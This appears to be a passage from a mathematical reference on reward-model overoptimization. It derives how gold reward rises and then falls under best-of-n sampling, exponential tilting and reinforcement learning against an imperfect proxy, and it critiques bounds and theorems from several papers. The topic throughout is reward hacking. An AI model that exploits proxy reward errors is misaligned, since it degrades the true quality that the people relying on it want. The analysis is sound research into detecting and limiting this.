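K says where a point belongs on the horizontal axis. To find its height, note that best-of-n looks only at proxy scores when it chooses. It changes how often each proxy quantile appears, but among answers at the same quantile it keeps the base policy's proportions. Let g(u) be the average gold reward V of the base policy's answers at proxy quantile u, averaged over prompts as well. The gain in gold reward over the base policy is then

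R(n) = ∫ g(u) · n·u^(n−1) du − ∫ g(u) du.

The gold curve for best-of-n depends on the reward models only through g, so two proxies that make very different mistakes produce the same curve if they have the same g. With a large pool of answers that have both proxy and gold scores, researchers can estimate g once and compute R(n) for any n well below the size of the pool.

For large n, nearly all the weight lies close to u = 1. The rarity of an answer, defined as s = −log(1−u), spreads out that end of the scale. The top 37% of proxy scores have s above 1, the top 5% have s above 3, and the top 0.7% have s above 5. Raising the threshold by 1 makes the answers above it e ≈ 2.7 times rarer. Under the base policy, s has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the largest of n such values averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about log n + 0.58.

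Suppose that g falls by a fixed amount β for each unit of s. Then

R(n) = −β · (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ −β · (log n − 0.42).

Gao and colleagues' fitted best-of-n law has the term −β·d², where d² is close to log n − 1 for large n. A component −β(s − 1) in g gives the same term apart from a constant of about 0.58β. The falling part of their parabola therefore implies that the average gold reward drops by the same amount each time the fraction of answers with higher proxy scores shrinks by a factor of e. The rising part, α·d, needs a component of g that grows roughly as the square root of s. Anyone with a pool of answers that have both proxy and gold scores could check both claims by averaging V within slices of s, without fitting a curve to R(n).

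The integral also shows that as n grows beyond the range of the experiments, R(n) approaches g(1) minus the base policy's average. If g is finite at u = 1, the gold curve must level off, whereas the parabola keeps falling. At n = 60,000 the typical chosen answer has s of about 11, and an experiment of that size gives almost no information about g at larger s.

Reinforcement learning has no equivalent formula. It can change the proportions of answers that share a quantile and lead a policy to frequently produce answers that the base policy would never have produced in 60,000 tries. The base policy's g gives little information about those answers.

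### When the curve has a single peak

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the same quantile scale to study how many times a gold curve can turn. In their toy example, g(u) is proportional to u^12·(1−u), scaled so that its maximum is 1. It rises until u = 12/13, about 0.92, then falls to zero at u = 1. The average gold reward under best-of-n then has a closed form, proportional to n / ((n+12)(n+13)). It rises from 0.19 at n = 1 to a peak of 0.68 at both n = 12 and n = 13, then falls back to 0.19 at n = 156. On the d axis, n = 156 is about 1.6 times as far out as the peak, whereas the fitted parabola loses its gain at twice the peak distance, so a single hump in g does not by itself produce the parabola.

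They then state a general theorem. It concerns any family of distributions with a strength parameter θ (for best-of-n, θ is n) that meets these conditions:

- Raising θ always shifts weight upward, in the sense that for θ2 > θ1 the ratio of the two densities strictly increases with u.
- The rate of change of the log-density with respect to θ is continuous in u and strictly increasing in u.
- The gold reward is bounded, non-negative and not zero everywhere.

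Under the theorem's conditions, the average gold reward, as a function of θ, always rises, always falls, or has exactly one turning point. Best-of-n meets the first two conditions, since the ratio of its density at a larger n to its density at a smaller n is a constant times a positive power of u, and the derivative of its log density with respect to n is 1/n + log u.

The theorem is false as stated. One counterexample is the bounded, non-negative function g with g(u) = 1 for u between 0.5 and 0.9 and for u above 0.999, and g(u) = 0 elsewhere. The average gold reward under best-of-n is then 0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n, which equals 0.401 at n = 1, peaks at 0.607 at n = 3, falls to 0.053 at n = 45, and then rises towards 1. At n = 1,000 it is 0.632, above the first peak. Most answers that the proxy scores highly are bad here, but the very highest-scoring ones are good. Real reward models may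 seldom behave this way, but the theorem's conditions allow it.

The proof misapplies a classical result about sign changes. That result limits how often an average can change sign as θ varies, provided the function being averaged stays fixed. In the proof, this function contains the rate of change of the log-density, which depends on θ.

A narrower version does hold for best-of-n. If g is smooth, integrating by parts gives the slope of the gold curve:

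R′(n) = ∫ g′(u) · (−log u) · u^n du.

Suppose g rises up to some quantile u0 and falls after it. Dividing the integral by u0^n replaces u^n with (u/u0)^n without changing the integral's sign. As n increases, the positive contributions from below u0 shrink and the negative ones from above u0 grow. The slope can therefore change sign only once, from positive to negative, so the gold curve has at most one peak. This condition is on g, which researchers can measure, and it holds in the toy example.

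Khalaf and colleagues also sort gold curves into four types by the slope of g at the two ends. If g rises at u = 0 and falls at u = 1, they predict a gain followed by a decline. But g(u) = u·(1−u) satisfies this condition and gives an average of n / ((n+1)(n+2)), which is 1/6 at both n = 1 and n = 2 and lower for every larger n. The average does peak, at n of about 1.4, but no whole number of samples beats the base policy (n = 1), so the slopes at the ends are not enough to tell whether best-of-n sampling gives an improvement in practice.

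Besides best-of-n, the paper treats two related sampling methods:

- Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λU). At λ = 0 it reproduces the base policy, and for very large λ it becomes best-of-n.
- Best-of-Poisson runs best-of-n with a random n, equal to 1 plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ.

The paper applies the theorem to best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, and states that the guarantee does not extend to soft best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson is mainly of interest because its density, (μu + 1)·exp(μ(u−1)), is very close to exponential tilting applied to the quantile u. At the same average quantile, the two differ in K by at most 0.007 nats. Best-of-Poisson can therefore sample almost exactly from a tilted policy with little computation, avoiding the sum over every possible answer that would otherwise be required.

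HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the peak of the gold curve. It takes a set of answers with both proxy and gold scores, converts the proxy scores to quantiles, and solves numerically for the parameter at which the gold reward stops improving. For best-of-n the equation is ∫ g(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the gold scores once, from a strong language model acting as a judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use.

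One experiment used 60,000 generated summaries of a single Reddit post and a proxy corrupted at the top of its range. When the proxy was wrong on only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ did about 10% better than plain best-of-n once n reached about 50. A second experiment reused the setup of Coste and colleagues, with 12,600 answers per prompt and 44-million-parameter proxies. Where the gold reward rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the peak value and avoided the decline.

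However, the scores that HedgeTune needs are enough to compute R(n) for every n from the quantile integral. Plotting R(n) and picking its highest point takes little extra work and avoids a risk of root-finding, which can stop at a trough or at the lower of two peaks if g has more than one hump.

### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

Different methods can reach different proxy rewards at the same K, so best-of-n may fall short of the best result possible at that K. Beirami and colleagues measure this shortfall using the win rate, the probability that the proxy scores the chosen answer higher than a fresh answer from the base policy. The win rate of best-of-n is n/(n+1), or less if answers repeat. When no two answers share a score, the win rate equals the average quantile of the chosen answer, and the policy with the highest possible win rate at a given K is an exponential tilt of u.

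| n | K (nats) | Best-of-n win rate | Highest possible at this K | Threshold sampling at this K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.667 | 0.676 | 0.588 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.804 | 0.735 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.920 |

At n = 2, the win rate of best-of-n against the base model is less than one percentage point below the highest possible at the same KL divergence K. From n = 16 on, the gap is almost zero. Threshold sampling, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, draws answers until one scores above a fixed threshold. If an answer passes with probability w, then K = log(1/w) and the win rate is 1 − w/2. Threshold sampling gets less reward than best-of-n at the same K, but it needs fewer draws, averaging about 6 at the K of best-of-16.

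Beirami and colleagues also worked through a prompt with only three answers, which had probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Best-of-n and the optimal policy gave these answers quite different probabilities, yet their curves of win rate against K nearly coincided. Beirami and colleagues cite two other papers that also found best-of-n to be optimal or nearly so. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) showed that best-of-n achieves an optimal tradeoff between reward and K in an asymptotic limit. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) found only a small gap in win rate between best-of-n and the optimal policy when each individual answer has a vanishingly small probability.

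Best-of-n falls slightly further below the theoretical limit for raw scores than for win rates. Mroueh proved that if the proxy scores under the base policy are sub-Gaussian with scale σ, a policy with KL divergence K from the base policy can raise the average score by at most σ·√(2K). If the scores are normally distributed, best-of-16 raises the average by 1.77σ, which is 92% of the limit of 1.92σ.

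He also bounded the distance between the best-of-n policy and the policy with the highest proxy reward under a KL budget Δ. With rewards between −M and M and n = e^Δ, the KL divergence from the first policy to the second is at most

√(2π) · Mλ · (e^(2Mλ) − 1) · e^(−Δ/2),

where λ is the strength of the exponential tilt that uses up the budget. The last factor shrinks as the budget grows, but λ grows too, and it sits inside an exponential. If the base policy's rewards are spread evenly between −M and M and the budget is 1 nat, the bound comes to about 8,700 nats, while the actual divergence is about 0.35. Part of that 0.35 arises because best-of-n with n = e^Δ does not use the whole budget. Its K is Δ − 1 + e^(−Δ), or 0.37 here. The direct calculation in the table is therefore much better evidence for near-optimality than this bound.

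All of these results concern the proxy reward. A method that raises U at almost the lowest possible K can still lower V.

### Bounds that allow for an inaccurate proxy

Mroueh also tried to carry his bounds over to the gold reward. If the proxy is never off by more than c, so that the reward error X always lies between −c and c, then best-of-n can raise the gold reward by at most

σ·√(2K) + 2c·T,

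where K is the best-of-n formula and T is the total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved. T is 0.25 for n = 2 and 0.78 for n = 16, and it never exceeds 1. Both terms increase with n, so the bound keeps rising and cannot predict a fall. The assumption even works against one. If X stays within fixed limits, the gold gain is never more than 2c below the proxy gain. A proxy reward that rises without limit must then eventually pull the gold reward up with it.

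For exponential tilting, he derived a bound that looks more like the fitted parabola. The gain in gold reward is at most σ·√(2K) − δ·K′, where K′ is the KL divergence of a policy tilted by the gold reward itself, not the K on the horizontal axis. But he obtains the negative term by assuming that the proxy's overestimate, averaged in a particular exponential way, is at least δ·K′ for some positive δ, so he assumes the fall rather than deriving it. The result is also only an upper limit on V, so the real curve could have another shape below it.

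In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) bound the regret of soft best-of-n with a wrong proxy, meaning the gap between the highest achievable gold reward and the gold reward that soft best-of-n obtains. They assume that both rewards lie between 0 and a fixed maximum, and they measure the proxy's error by an exponentially weighted average of its squared error over the base policy's answers, with an adjustable weight. At zero weight this is the mean squared error, and at infinite weight it is the largest squared error on any answer.

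Aminian and colleagues identify conditions under which soft best-of-n has a lower regret bound than plain best-of-n, and report that smoothing helped in experiments, especially with poor proxies. Intuitively, a small λ keeps the sampler from always choosing the top-scoring response, which is where a bad proxy does the most damage. Comparing two upper bounds does not prove that the real regrets are in the same order, so the experiments matter more here than the theory. Aminian and colleagues also use the word overoptimization for any case in which the proxy has some error, so a guarantee about it need not involve a gold reward that rises and then falls.

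No bound that depends only on K could imply that fall. With the base policy and the proxy fixed, each n has the same K whatever the gold reward is, yet the gold curve rises for every n if V = U and falls from the start if V = −U. Any derivation of the peak therefore has to add an assumption about g, that is, about how the reward error X behaves among the answers that the proxy scores highest.

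## Curves derived from Gaussian rewards and from small steps

The simplest assumption about the reward error is that it is random noise, unrelated to an answer's true quality. If rewards are normally distributed, this assumption gives a gold curve that never falls, so deriving the peak requires a different assumption. Calculations in this section without a named source are this reference's own.

### Noise that is independent of quality

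Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed among the base policy's answers, both with mean 0, and that U = V + X. Gao and colleagues proved that among answers with proxy reward u, the average gold reward is

E[V | U = u] = c·u, where c = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The proof uses the remainder V − c·U. Its covariance with U is Var(V) − c·(Var(V) + Var(X)), which is zero by the definition of c. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the remainder averages 0 at every value of U, and V averages c·u when U = u.

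If the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, c is one half, and an answer with a proxy score of +2 has an average gold reward of +1. Best-of-n and exponential tilting treat answers with equal U alike, so for the policies they produce, the gain in V is always c times the gain in U. This need not hold in reinforcement learning, which can favor some answers over others with the same U.

Since c is positive, V cannot fall while U rises, and Gao and colleagues concluded that the fall they measured needs some other explanation.

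They also covered non-normal errors that always stay within a small distance δ of their mean. At any fixed u, the formula is then off by an amount that shrinks faster than Var(X) as δ goes to zero. It fails for very large u, because V can never be more than δ below U, while the gap between c·u and u grows without limit. Their conclusion still holds, because when V is normal and X is any independent error, the slope of E[V | U = u] is 1 − Var(X | U = u)/Var(V). Here Var(X | U = u) is at most δ², so this slope is positive everywhere as long as δ is smaller than the standard deviation of V.

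### The best policy at a given KL divergence

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that exponential tilting is the only policy that reaches the highest average proxy reward at a given K. Their algebra compares the tilted policy φ with any other policy ψ:

KL(ψ‖φ) = K(ψ) − K(φ) + λ · (average U under φ − average U under ψ).

The left side is never negative, so if ψ has moved no further from the base policy than φ, the bracket cannot be negative and φ has at least as high a proxy reward. If such a ψ comes within ε of the best proxy reward, its divergence from φ is at most λε. A training method that produces a policy very different from the tilted one must therefore give up some proxy reward.

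Now let U and V be jointly normal with standard deviations σ_U and σ_V and correlation ρ. Reweighting a normal distribution by exp(λU) moves its mean by λσ_U² and leaves its spread unchanged. The divergence is

K = λ · (average U) − log E[exp(λU)] = λ²σ_U² − λ²σ_U²/2 = λ²σ_U²/2,

so d = λσ_U/√2, and the proxy gain is √2·σ_U·d. The average of V moves by λ·Cov(U,V) = λρσ_Uσ_V, which gives

V(d) = √2 · ρ · σ_V · d.

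In terms of the fitted laws, α = √2·ρ·σ_V and β = 0. With σ_V = 1 and noise and signal of equal variance, ρ is 0.71 and α is 1.

Gao and colleagues interpreted the gap between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of optimization that goes into noise. In this model, the gap is √2·Var(X)/σ_U, which depends on the scale of the scores. The ratio of α to the proxy's slope is more useful because it doesn't depend on that scale. It equals c, the share of the proxy gain that is real.

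The curve is a straight line whenever U and V are jointly normal, even if the error is correlated with V, positively or negatively. A strong enough negative correlation makes V fall from the start, but no value of ρ produces a rise followed by a fall.

The slope also has an upper limit that applies to every method. Aouad and colleagues assume independent, normally distributed gold rewards and a base policy that chooses without regard to them. For any positive t, an entropy inequality then bounds the gold gain of any other policy by K/t + tσ_V²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ_V, where it equals σ_V·√(2K) = √2·σ_V·d, the gain that tilting achieves with a perfect proxy. Gold reward can therefore rise no faster than in proportion to d. The bound keeps rising with d, so it does not explain why gold reward falls.

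### Best-of-n with normal rewards

Under best-of-n, the average proxy gain is σ_U times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, and the gold gain is ρσ_V times the same number.

| n | d | Expected maximum of n draws | Gain from tilting at the same d | Expected maximum divided by d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.439 | 0.564 | 0.622 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 1.355 | 1.766 | 1.916 | 1.30 |
| 1,000 | 2.431 | 3.241 | 3.438 | 1.33 |
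| 60,000 | 3.163 | 4.271 | 4.473 | 1.35 |

The last column rises slowly toward √2 ≈ 1.41, so the proxy curve for normal rewards bends very slightly upward. Gao and colleagues measured proxy scores that bend slightly downward, possibly because the highest proxy scores are less spread out than in a normal distribution. Repeated answers could also be the cause, because they make the usual formula overestimate K, which stretches the horizontal axis most at large n. The measured curves don't distinguish between these explanations.

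Best-of-n and tilting also converge in more realistic models of text. Yang and colleagues proved that for n = e^K the two become equivalent as answers get longer, assuming that the language model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. In their example with three possible tokens, answers of 10 tokens and n of about 3, the average mix of tokens under best-of-n was already very close to the tilted policy's. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the result to models in which each token depends on earlier ones, proving that the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by answer length, goes to zero. The total divergence may still grow, but more slowly than the length.

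### Small steps and the initial straight line

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found the linear relationship without assuming normal rewards. When they trained policies of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the reward model's score rose almost linearly with d. The lines were roughly parallel when they used one reward model for all policy sizes.

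They explain this by considering a small change δπ in the policy. K is approximately quadratic in δπ, as in the two-answer example of the first section. The change in reward is approximately linear in δπ, because the base policy has not been optimized for the reward and so has no reason to be at a maximum or minimum of it. The change in reward is therefore approximately proportional to the square root of K. They inferred that the policy change stayed small for most of their training.

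The argument is sound near the origin, but a straight line does not show that the policy has changed little, because jointly normal rewards give an exactly straight line at every distance. At d = 3, for example, K is 9 nats, and a typical answer from the optimized policy is about 8,000 times as likely as it was under the base policy.

Long answers may reconcile the two views. In the token-by-token model of Yang and colleagues, tilting changes every token's distribution in the same way, and the divergences add up. Nine nats spread over 200 tokens is 0.045 nats per token, a small change. The total reward is a sum of many independent contributions, so it is close to normal. In this model, for a fixed d, the relative size of the curvature shrinks as one over the square root of the answer's length. Real reward models do not add up scores token by token, so this is only a plausible reason for the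 long straight stretch.

Bai and colleagues also guessed that the line might be an upper bound on reward at a given K, and a version of that guess for sub-Gaussian rewards follows from the σ·√(2K) inequality. But their scores came from the same reward model that the policy was trained on. Separately, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized against only one of them. The two models agreed early in training, but later the unused model gave lower scores.

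### The slope of the gold curve is a covariance

The normal model gives the same slope everywhere, but for other rewards the slope depends on how far the policy has moved. Under tilting, it follows a simple rule:

rate of change of the average V, as λ grows = Cov_λ(U, V),

where the subscript means that the covariance is taken over the answers of the current, tilted policy. To derive it, write the average of V as Σπ0·V·exp(λU) divided by Σπ0·exp(λU) and differentiate. The quotient rule gives the average of UV minus the product of the averages. The rule is standard for exponential families, and *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses it for how much probability moves onto a set of difficult cases.

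A prompt with three equally likely answers makes this concrete:

| Answer | U | V | Probability under the base policy | Probability at λ = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 33% | 61% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 33% | 35% |
| C | −3 | −2 | 33% | 4% |

The covariance is positive at first, mainly because both rewards give C a very low value. Tilting moves probability away from C, so the average of V rises from 0. Once C is nearly gone, the covariance depends mainly on A and B, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order. The covariance reaches zero at λ ≈ 0.56, where the average of V peaks at 0.63. Further tilting moves probability from B to A, and the average returns to 0.

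K also rises with λ, at the rate λ·Var_λ(U), a formula that Khalaf and colleagues derive for exponential families in general. Gold reward therefore peaks at the same policy whether it is plotted against λ or d. On a plot of V against U, the slope at any point is Cov_λ(U,V)/Var_λ(U), the slope of an ordinary regression of V on U across the current policy's answers. Anyone with gold scores for a sample of those answers can estimate it. The slope is zero when Cov_λ(U,X) = Var_λ(U), where an extra point of proxy reward is, on average, an extra point of error.

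The rule needs a small change for sampling methods. In best-of-n, the covariance is between V and log u, where u is the answer's proxy quantile. For soft best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues give two different conditions for the peak. In their main text, the covariance of V and u over the final output is zero. In their appendix, the average of the covariances within each batch of n drawn answers is zero. The appendix version is right, because changing λ only changes the choice within a batch. The ordinary covariance also includes differences between batches, which λ does not affect, so it can still be positive when V has peaked.

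### What the first two terms of the curve measure

For small λ, the covariance rule turns into a series in d. Shift U and V so that both average 0 under the base policy. To second order,

average V = λ·Cov(U,V) + (λ²/2)·E[U²V],

K = (λ²/2)·Var(U) + (λ³/3)·E[U³].

The leading term of K also appears in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment*. Solving the second line for λ and substituting gives

V(d) ≈ Cov(U,V)·√(2/Var(U)) · d + ( E[U²V]/Var(U) − (2/3)·Cov(U,V)·E[U³]/Var(U)² ) · d².

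The linear coefficient depends on how well the proxy tracks V on answers sampled from the base policy. If the proxy scores are symmetric, E[U³] is zero and the coefficient of d² is E[U²V]/Var(U). This coefficient is negative when answers with extreme proxy scores, whether high or low, have below-average gold reward. Setting V = U, without assuming symmetry, gives the proxy curve, whose d² coefficient is E[U³]/(3·Var(U)). The proxy curve therefore initially bends downward if the base policy's scores have a longer tail on the low side.

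Any curve of this kind with finite moments is approximately α·d − β·d² near the origin, just as any smooth function is approximately a parabola near a point. This does not justify using a parabola out to d ≈ 3, where Gao and colleagues tested it. Suppose U is standard normal and the average gold reward at proxy score z is 1.15z − 0.05z³. Tilting then gives a gain of √2·d − 0.141·d³. The d² coefficient is zero, yet the curve peaks at d = 1.83 and then falls. A parabola fitted to it would have a positive β because of the d³ term. The fitted β therefore depends on the whole range, and the base policy's third moments need not predict it.

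### A model that produces the parabola

One assumption yields the best-of-n law over the whole range. Let U be standard normal, and let the average gold reward of answers with proxy score z be az − bz², with a and b positive. After tilting, z is normal with mean λ and variance 1, so its square averages λ² + 1. Subtracting the base policy's average, −b, leaves a gain of aλ − bλ². Since λ = √2·d,

V(d) = √2·a·d − 2b·d².

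So α = √2·a and β = 2b exactly. Gold reward peaks when the policy's average proxy score is a/(2b), the score that maximizes az − bz². Because z² grows like twice the logarithm of the answers' rarity, the formula also agrees with the earlier best-of-n result that a negative d² term corresponds to gold reward dropping by a fixed amount each time the answers become e times rarer.

Under best-of-n, the gain is a·E[M] − b(E[M²] − 1), where M is the maximum of the n draws. With a = 0.707 and b = 0.125, the coefficients under tilting are α = 1 and β = 0.25.

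| n | d | Gold gain, tilting | Gold gain, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.439 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 1.355 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 2.431 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| 60,000 | 3.163 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Best-of-n gets more gold reward than the tilted policy, which has the highest proxy reward. The proxy scores of best-of-n answers have a variance of about 0.12 at n = 1,000, while the tilted policy keeps a variance of 1 and so includes more answers with very high proxy scores, where quality is worst. The best-of-n curve is still almost a parabola. The coefficients α = 1.02 and β = 0.236 reproduce its four values to within about 0.01 and are close to the tilted policy's 1 and 0.25. As n grows, the leading terms of the two curves become the same.

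The model does not explain why gold reward turns down at high proxy scores, because the term −bz² assumes the downturn. If the proxy is normal, any nonzero b means that the error depends on the gold reward. By Cramér's theorem, two independent variables with a normal sum are both normal, so independent error would make the average gold reward a straight line, c·z. In the numerical example, average gold reward peaks at z = 2.83, among the top 1 in 430 of the base policy's answers. With enough answers scored by both reward models, researchers could check whether gold reward turns down near that point for real reward models.

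### Why reinforcement learning gives a different curve

Under the assumptions above, best-of-n and tilting produce nearly the same gold curve. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty ideally produces the tilted policy, so it should produce that curve too. Gao and colleagues instead fitted their reinforcement-learning runs with d·(α − β·log d), which has a different shape, with an infinite slope at the origin.

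That infinite slope is impossible for normal gold rewards, because no policy can then gain more than √2·σ_V·d. With σ_V = 1 and the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the fitted law exceeds this limit when d is below 0.36.

Tilting could produce a logarithmic law away from the origin if the average gold reward followed az − bz·log z at high proxy scores. The law would be roughly d·(α − β·log d), with β = √2·b and α = √2·(a − 0.35b). But best-of-n on the same reward models would then follow nearly the same curve, and Gao and colleagues found a parabola for it. If both methods stay near the optimum, one relation between proxy and gold reward cannot yield both laws, so at least one method, most likely reinforcement learning, must be some way from the optimum.

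Taking many small steps does not by itself explain the difference. If each update maximizes proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the previous policy, it multiplies the probabilities by exp(ηU) for some small η, so after k updates the policy is exactly the tilted one with λ = kη. K then grows with the square of the number of steps, as Gao and colleagues observed in runs without a KL penalty.

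PPO differs from this ideal because it changes a network's weights instead of setting each answer's probability separately. Even plain gradient ascent that treats each answer separately differs from it, because each change is scaled by the answer's current probability, so rare, high-scoring answers become more likely only slowly.

The route optimization takes can greatly change the gold reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes policies as points in a convex polytope, a many-sided region in which average reward is a linear function. A straight path in the direction of fastest proxy increase eventually hits the region's boundary and is deflected, and the gold reward can then start to fall. It can fall only if the angle between the proxy's and the gold reward's directions is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and the perpendicular to the boundary.

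For the three answers A, B and C, the region is a triangle, and the two angles are 41° and 11°. Following the proxy's direction removes C while raising A to 56% and B to 44%. V reaches 0.89 there, then falls to 0 as the path continues along the edge toward A. At the same K of 0.41 nats, the tilted policy has a higher proxy reward (1.62 against 1.56) but a V of only 0.59. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used more KL than best-of-n and peaked at a higher gold reward. An example with three invented answers can't establish the cause of that result, but it shows that a less efficient route can end up with better answers.

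Another candidate is KL from changes that have nothing to do with reward. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the divergence caused by a small change Δθ in the network's weights as ½·ΔθᵀFΔθ plus a cubic remainder, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each weight affects the output probabilities. The reward does not appear in this expression, so changes that affect neither U nor V still add to K.

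If the useful part of the change follows the best-of-n parabola, the fitted laws show how much of K must be wasted to produce the logarithmic curve. Suppose that all of K is useful at a quarter of the peak distance. The useful share must then drop to 47% at the peak, 31% at twice the peak distance and 24% at three times. A constant share would only rescale d and leave a parabola. With random noise in the updates, the useful share would rise instead, because noise adds to K in proportion to the number of steps while the useful part grows with the square of that number. The waste would have to grow faster than the useful part, perhaps because the proxy gives less and less guidance as the remaining answers all score highly.

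Two observations suggest that waste is not the whole explanation. First, if waste were the only difference between reinforcement learning and best-of-n, the two would coincide on a plot of V against U, because wasted changes affect neither reward. Gao and colleagues found them much more alike on that plot, but not identical. Second, a KL penalty should reduce waste and so, before the peak, raise both rewards at a given K. In their runs it raised only the proxy reward, though that result may depend on the training settings.

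A non-exhaustive literature search found no derivation of the d·log d term, and later work tends to assume it. *EPIG-Tree* (2026), a paper on how to divide computing effort among branching attempts at a problem, subtracts a penalty proportional to d² for selecting the best branch and to d·log d for reinforcement learning updates. It takes both forms from the fitted laws and leaves larger-scale tests of the penalty to future work.

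## How the tails of the reward error limit the curve

The gap between the proxy reward U and the gold reward V can grow only as fast as the optimized policy finds answers with large errors. If the reward error X is shifted to average 0 under the base policy, its average under an optimized policy equals the proxy gain minus the gold gain. The limit on this average depends on the upper tail of X, meaning how rare large overestimates are among the base policy's answers. A thin tail limits the gap at every distance d, whatever the relation between X and V, and a thick enough tail removes the limit.

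### Light-tailed errors

Take any policy π with divergence K, and any positive t for which Z, the average of exp(tX) over the base policy's answers, is finite. Let φ be the base policy tilted by exp(tX), so that φ(y) = π0(y)·exp(tX(y))/Z. Writing out the divergence of π from φ gives

KL(π‖φ) = K − t·(average X under π) + log Z.

The left side is never negative, so the average of X under π is at most (K + log Z)/t.

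If X is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, then log Z ≤ t²σ²/2 for every t, and the bound becomes K/t + tσ²/2, the same expression as in the earlier bound for normal gold rewards. Its smallest value gives

proxy gain − gold gain ≤ σ·√(2K) = √2·σ·d.

Mroueh states this inequality for rewards, but the proof works for any number attached to an answer, including the error.

The inequality rules out some curves. Tilting normal proxy scores with standard deviation σ_U raises U by √2·σ_U·d, so the gold gain is at least √2·(σ_U − σ)·d. If σ is smaller than σ_U, gold reward stays above a rising straight line and never returns to the base level. The inequality also implies that σ is at least the measured gap divided by √2·d. With the illustrative best-of-n coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25 and a proxy gain of √2·d, the gap at d = 3.16 is 3.8, so σ must be at least 0.85.

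The same proof shows that if the gold reward V is sub-Gaussian with scale 1, no policy can raise or lower its average by more than √2·d. The best-of-n law, d·(α − β·d), breaks this limit once d exceeds (α + √2)/β, so it must fail by then. With the coefficients above, that happens at d = 9.7, or 93 nats, far beyond what any sampling experiment can reach. The best-of-n law can therefore fit all the available data, but it can hold at every distance only if the low end of the gold reward has a thicker tail than a normal distribution. The reinforcement-learning law breaks the limit near the origin, at distances below exp((α − √2)/β), as it did for normal gold rewards.

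Exponential-type tails allow a larger gap. An error is sub-gamma, with scale σ and tail parameter c, if log Z ≤ t²σ²/(2(1 − ct)) for all t between 0 and 1/c. An exponential error with mean 1, shifted to average 0, has σ = 1 and c = 1. Every light-tailed error with finite variance satisfies the condition for some σ and c. Setting t = √(2K)/(σ + c·√(2K)) gives the second bound that Mroueh states:

proxy gain − gold gain ≤ √2·σ·d + c·d².

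If the proxy gain is A·d, the gold gain is therefore at least d·(A − √2·σ − c·d), which has the shape of the best-of-n law with β = c. The real curve may lie well above this floor. The earlier model, in which answers with proxy score z have an average gold reward of az − bz², comes close to the floor if V has no further scatter. Its error has c = 2b, which equals the model's β. With a = 0.707 and b = 0.125, the gap between proxy and gold gain at d = 3 is 3.49, and the upper bound on it is 3.70.

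Mroueh suggests that a base policy with heavier-tailed rewards would raise the ceiling on reward gains. The same ceiling also limits how much the reward error can grow, and a heavier tail in the error weakens that limit.

These bounds cover every policy. For the tilted policy, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the upper bound on the proxy gain with an equality that involves the Jeffreys divergence, the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. The equality follows from the tilted policy's log-ratio, which is λU minus a constant. Averaging it under each policy and adding the two divergences gives

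proxy gain = (KL(π‖π0) + KL(π0‖π)) / λ.

For normal scores, the two divergences are equal and the gain is √2·σ_U·d. For exponentially distributed scores with mean 1, the gain is λ/(1 − λ). This grows roughly like d² as λ approaches 1, so the proxy curve bends upward. The proxy curves that Gao and colleagues measured did not bend upward, so they give no evidence of an exponential upper tail in the proxy scores over the range explored.

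### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that no such bound exists for heavy-tailed errors, however small K is. Given any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, their Theorem 1 constructs another with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

The construction picks a high threshold m and raises the total probability of all values above m to C/m, for a constant C. It leaves the relative probabilities above m unchanged, and does the same below m. Suppose that X exceeds x with probability x^(−3) for x ≥ 1, and take C = 10:

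| Threshold m | Probability above m, before | Probability above m, after | K (nats) | Rise in the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^(−6) | 0.1 | 1.06 | 14.8 |
| 1,000 | 10^(−9) | 0.01 | 0.15 | 15.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^(−18) | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 15.0 |

The policy produces a value above m with probability 10/m, and such values average 1.5m here, so the average rises by more than 10. K is roughly 10/m times the logarithm of the factor by which the policy raises the probability of a value above m. That logarithm is only 16 at m = 1,000 and 30 at m = 1,000,000, so K approaches zero as m grows. If X is exponential instead, the logarithm grows in proportion to m, and K is about 10 nats at both values of m.

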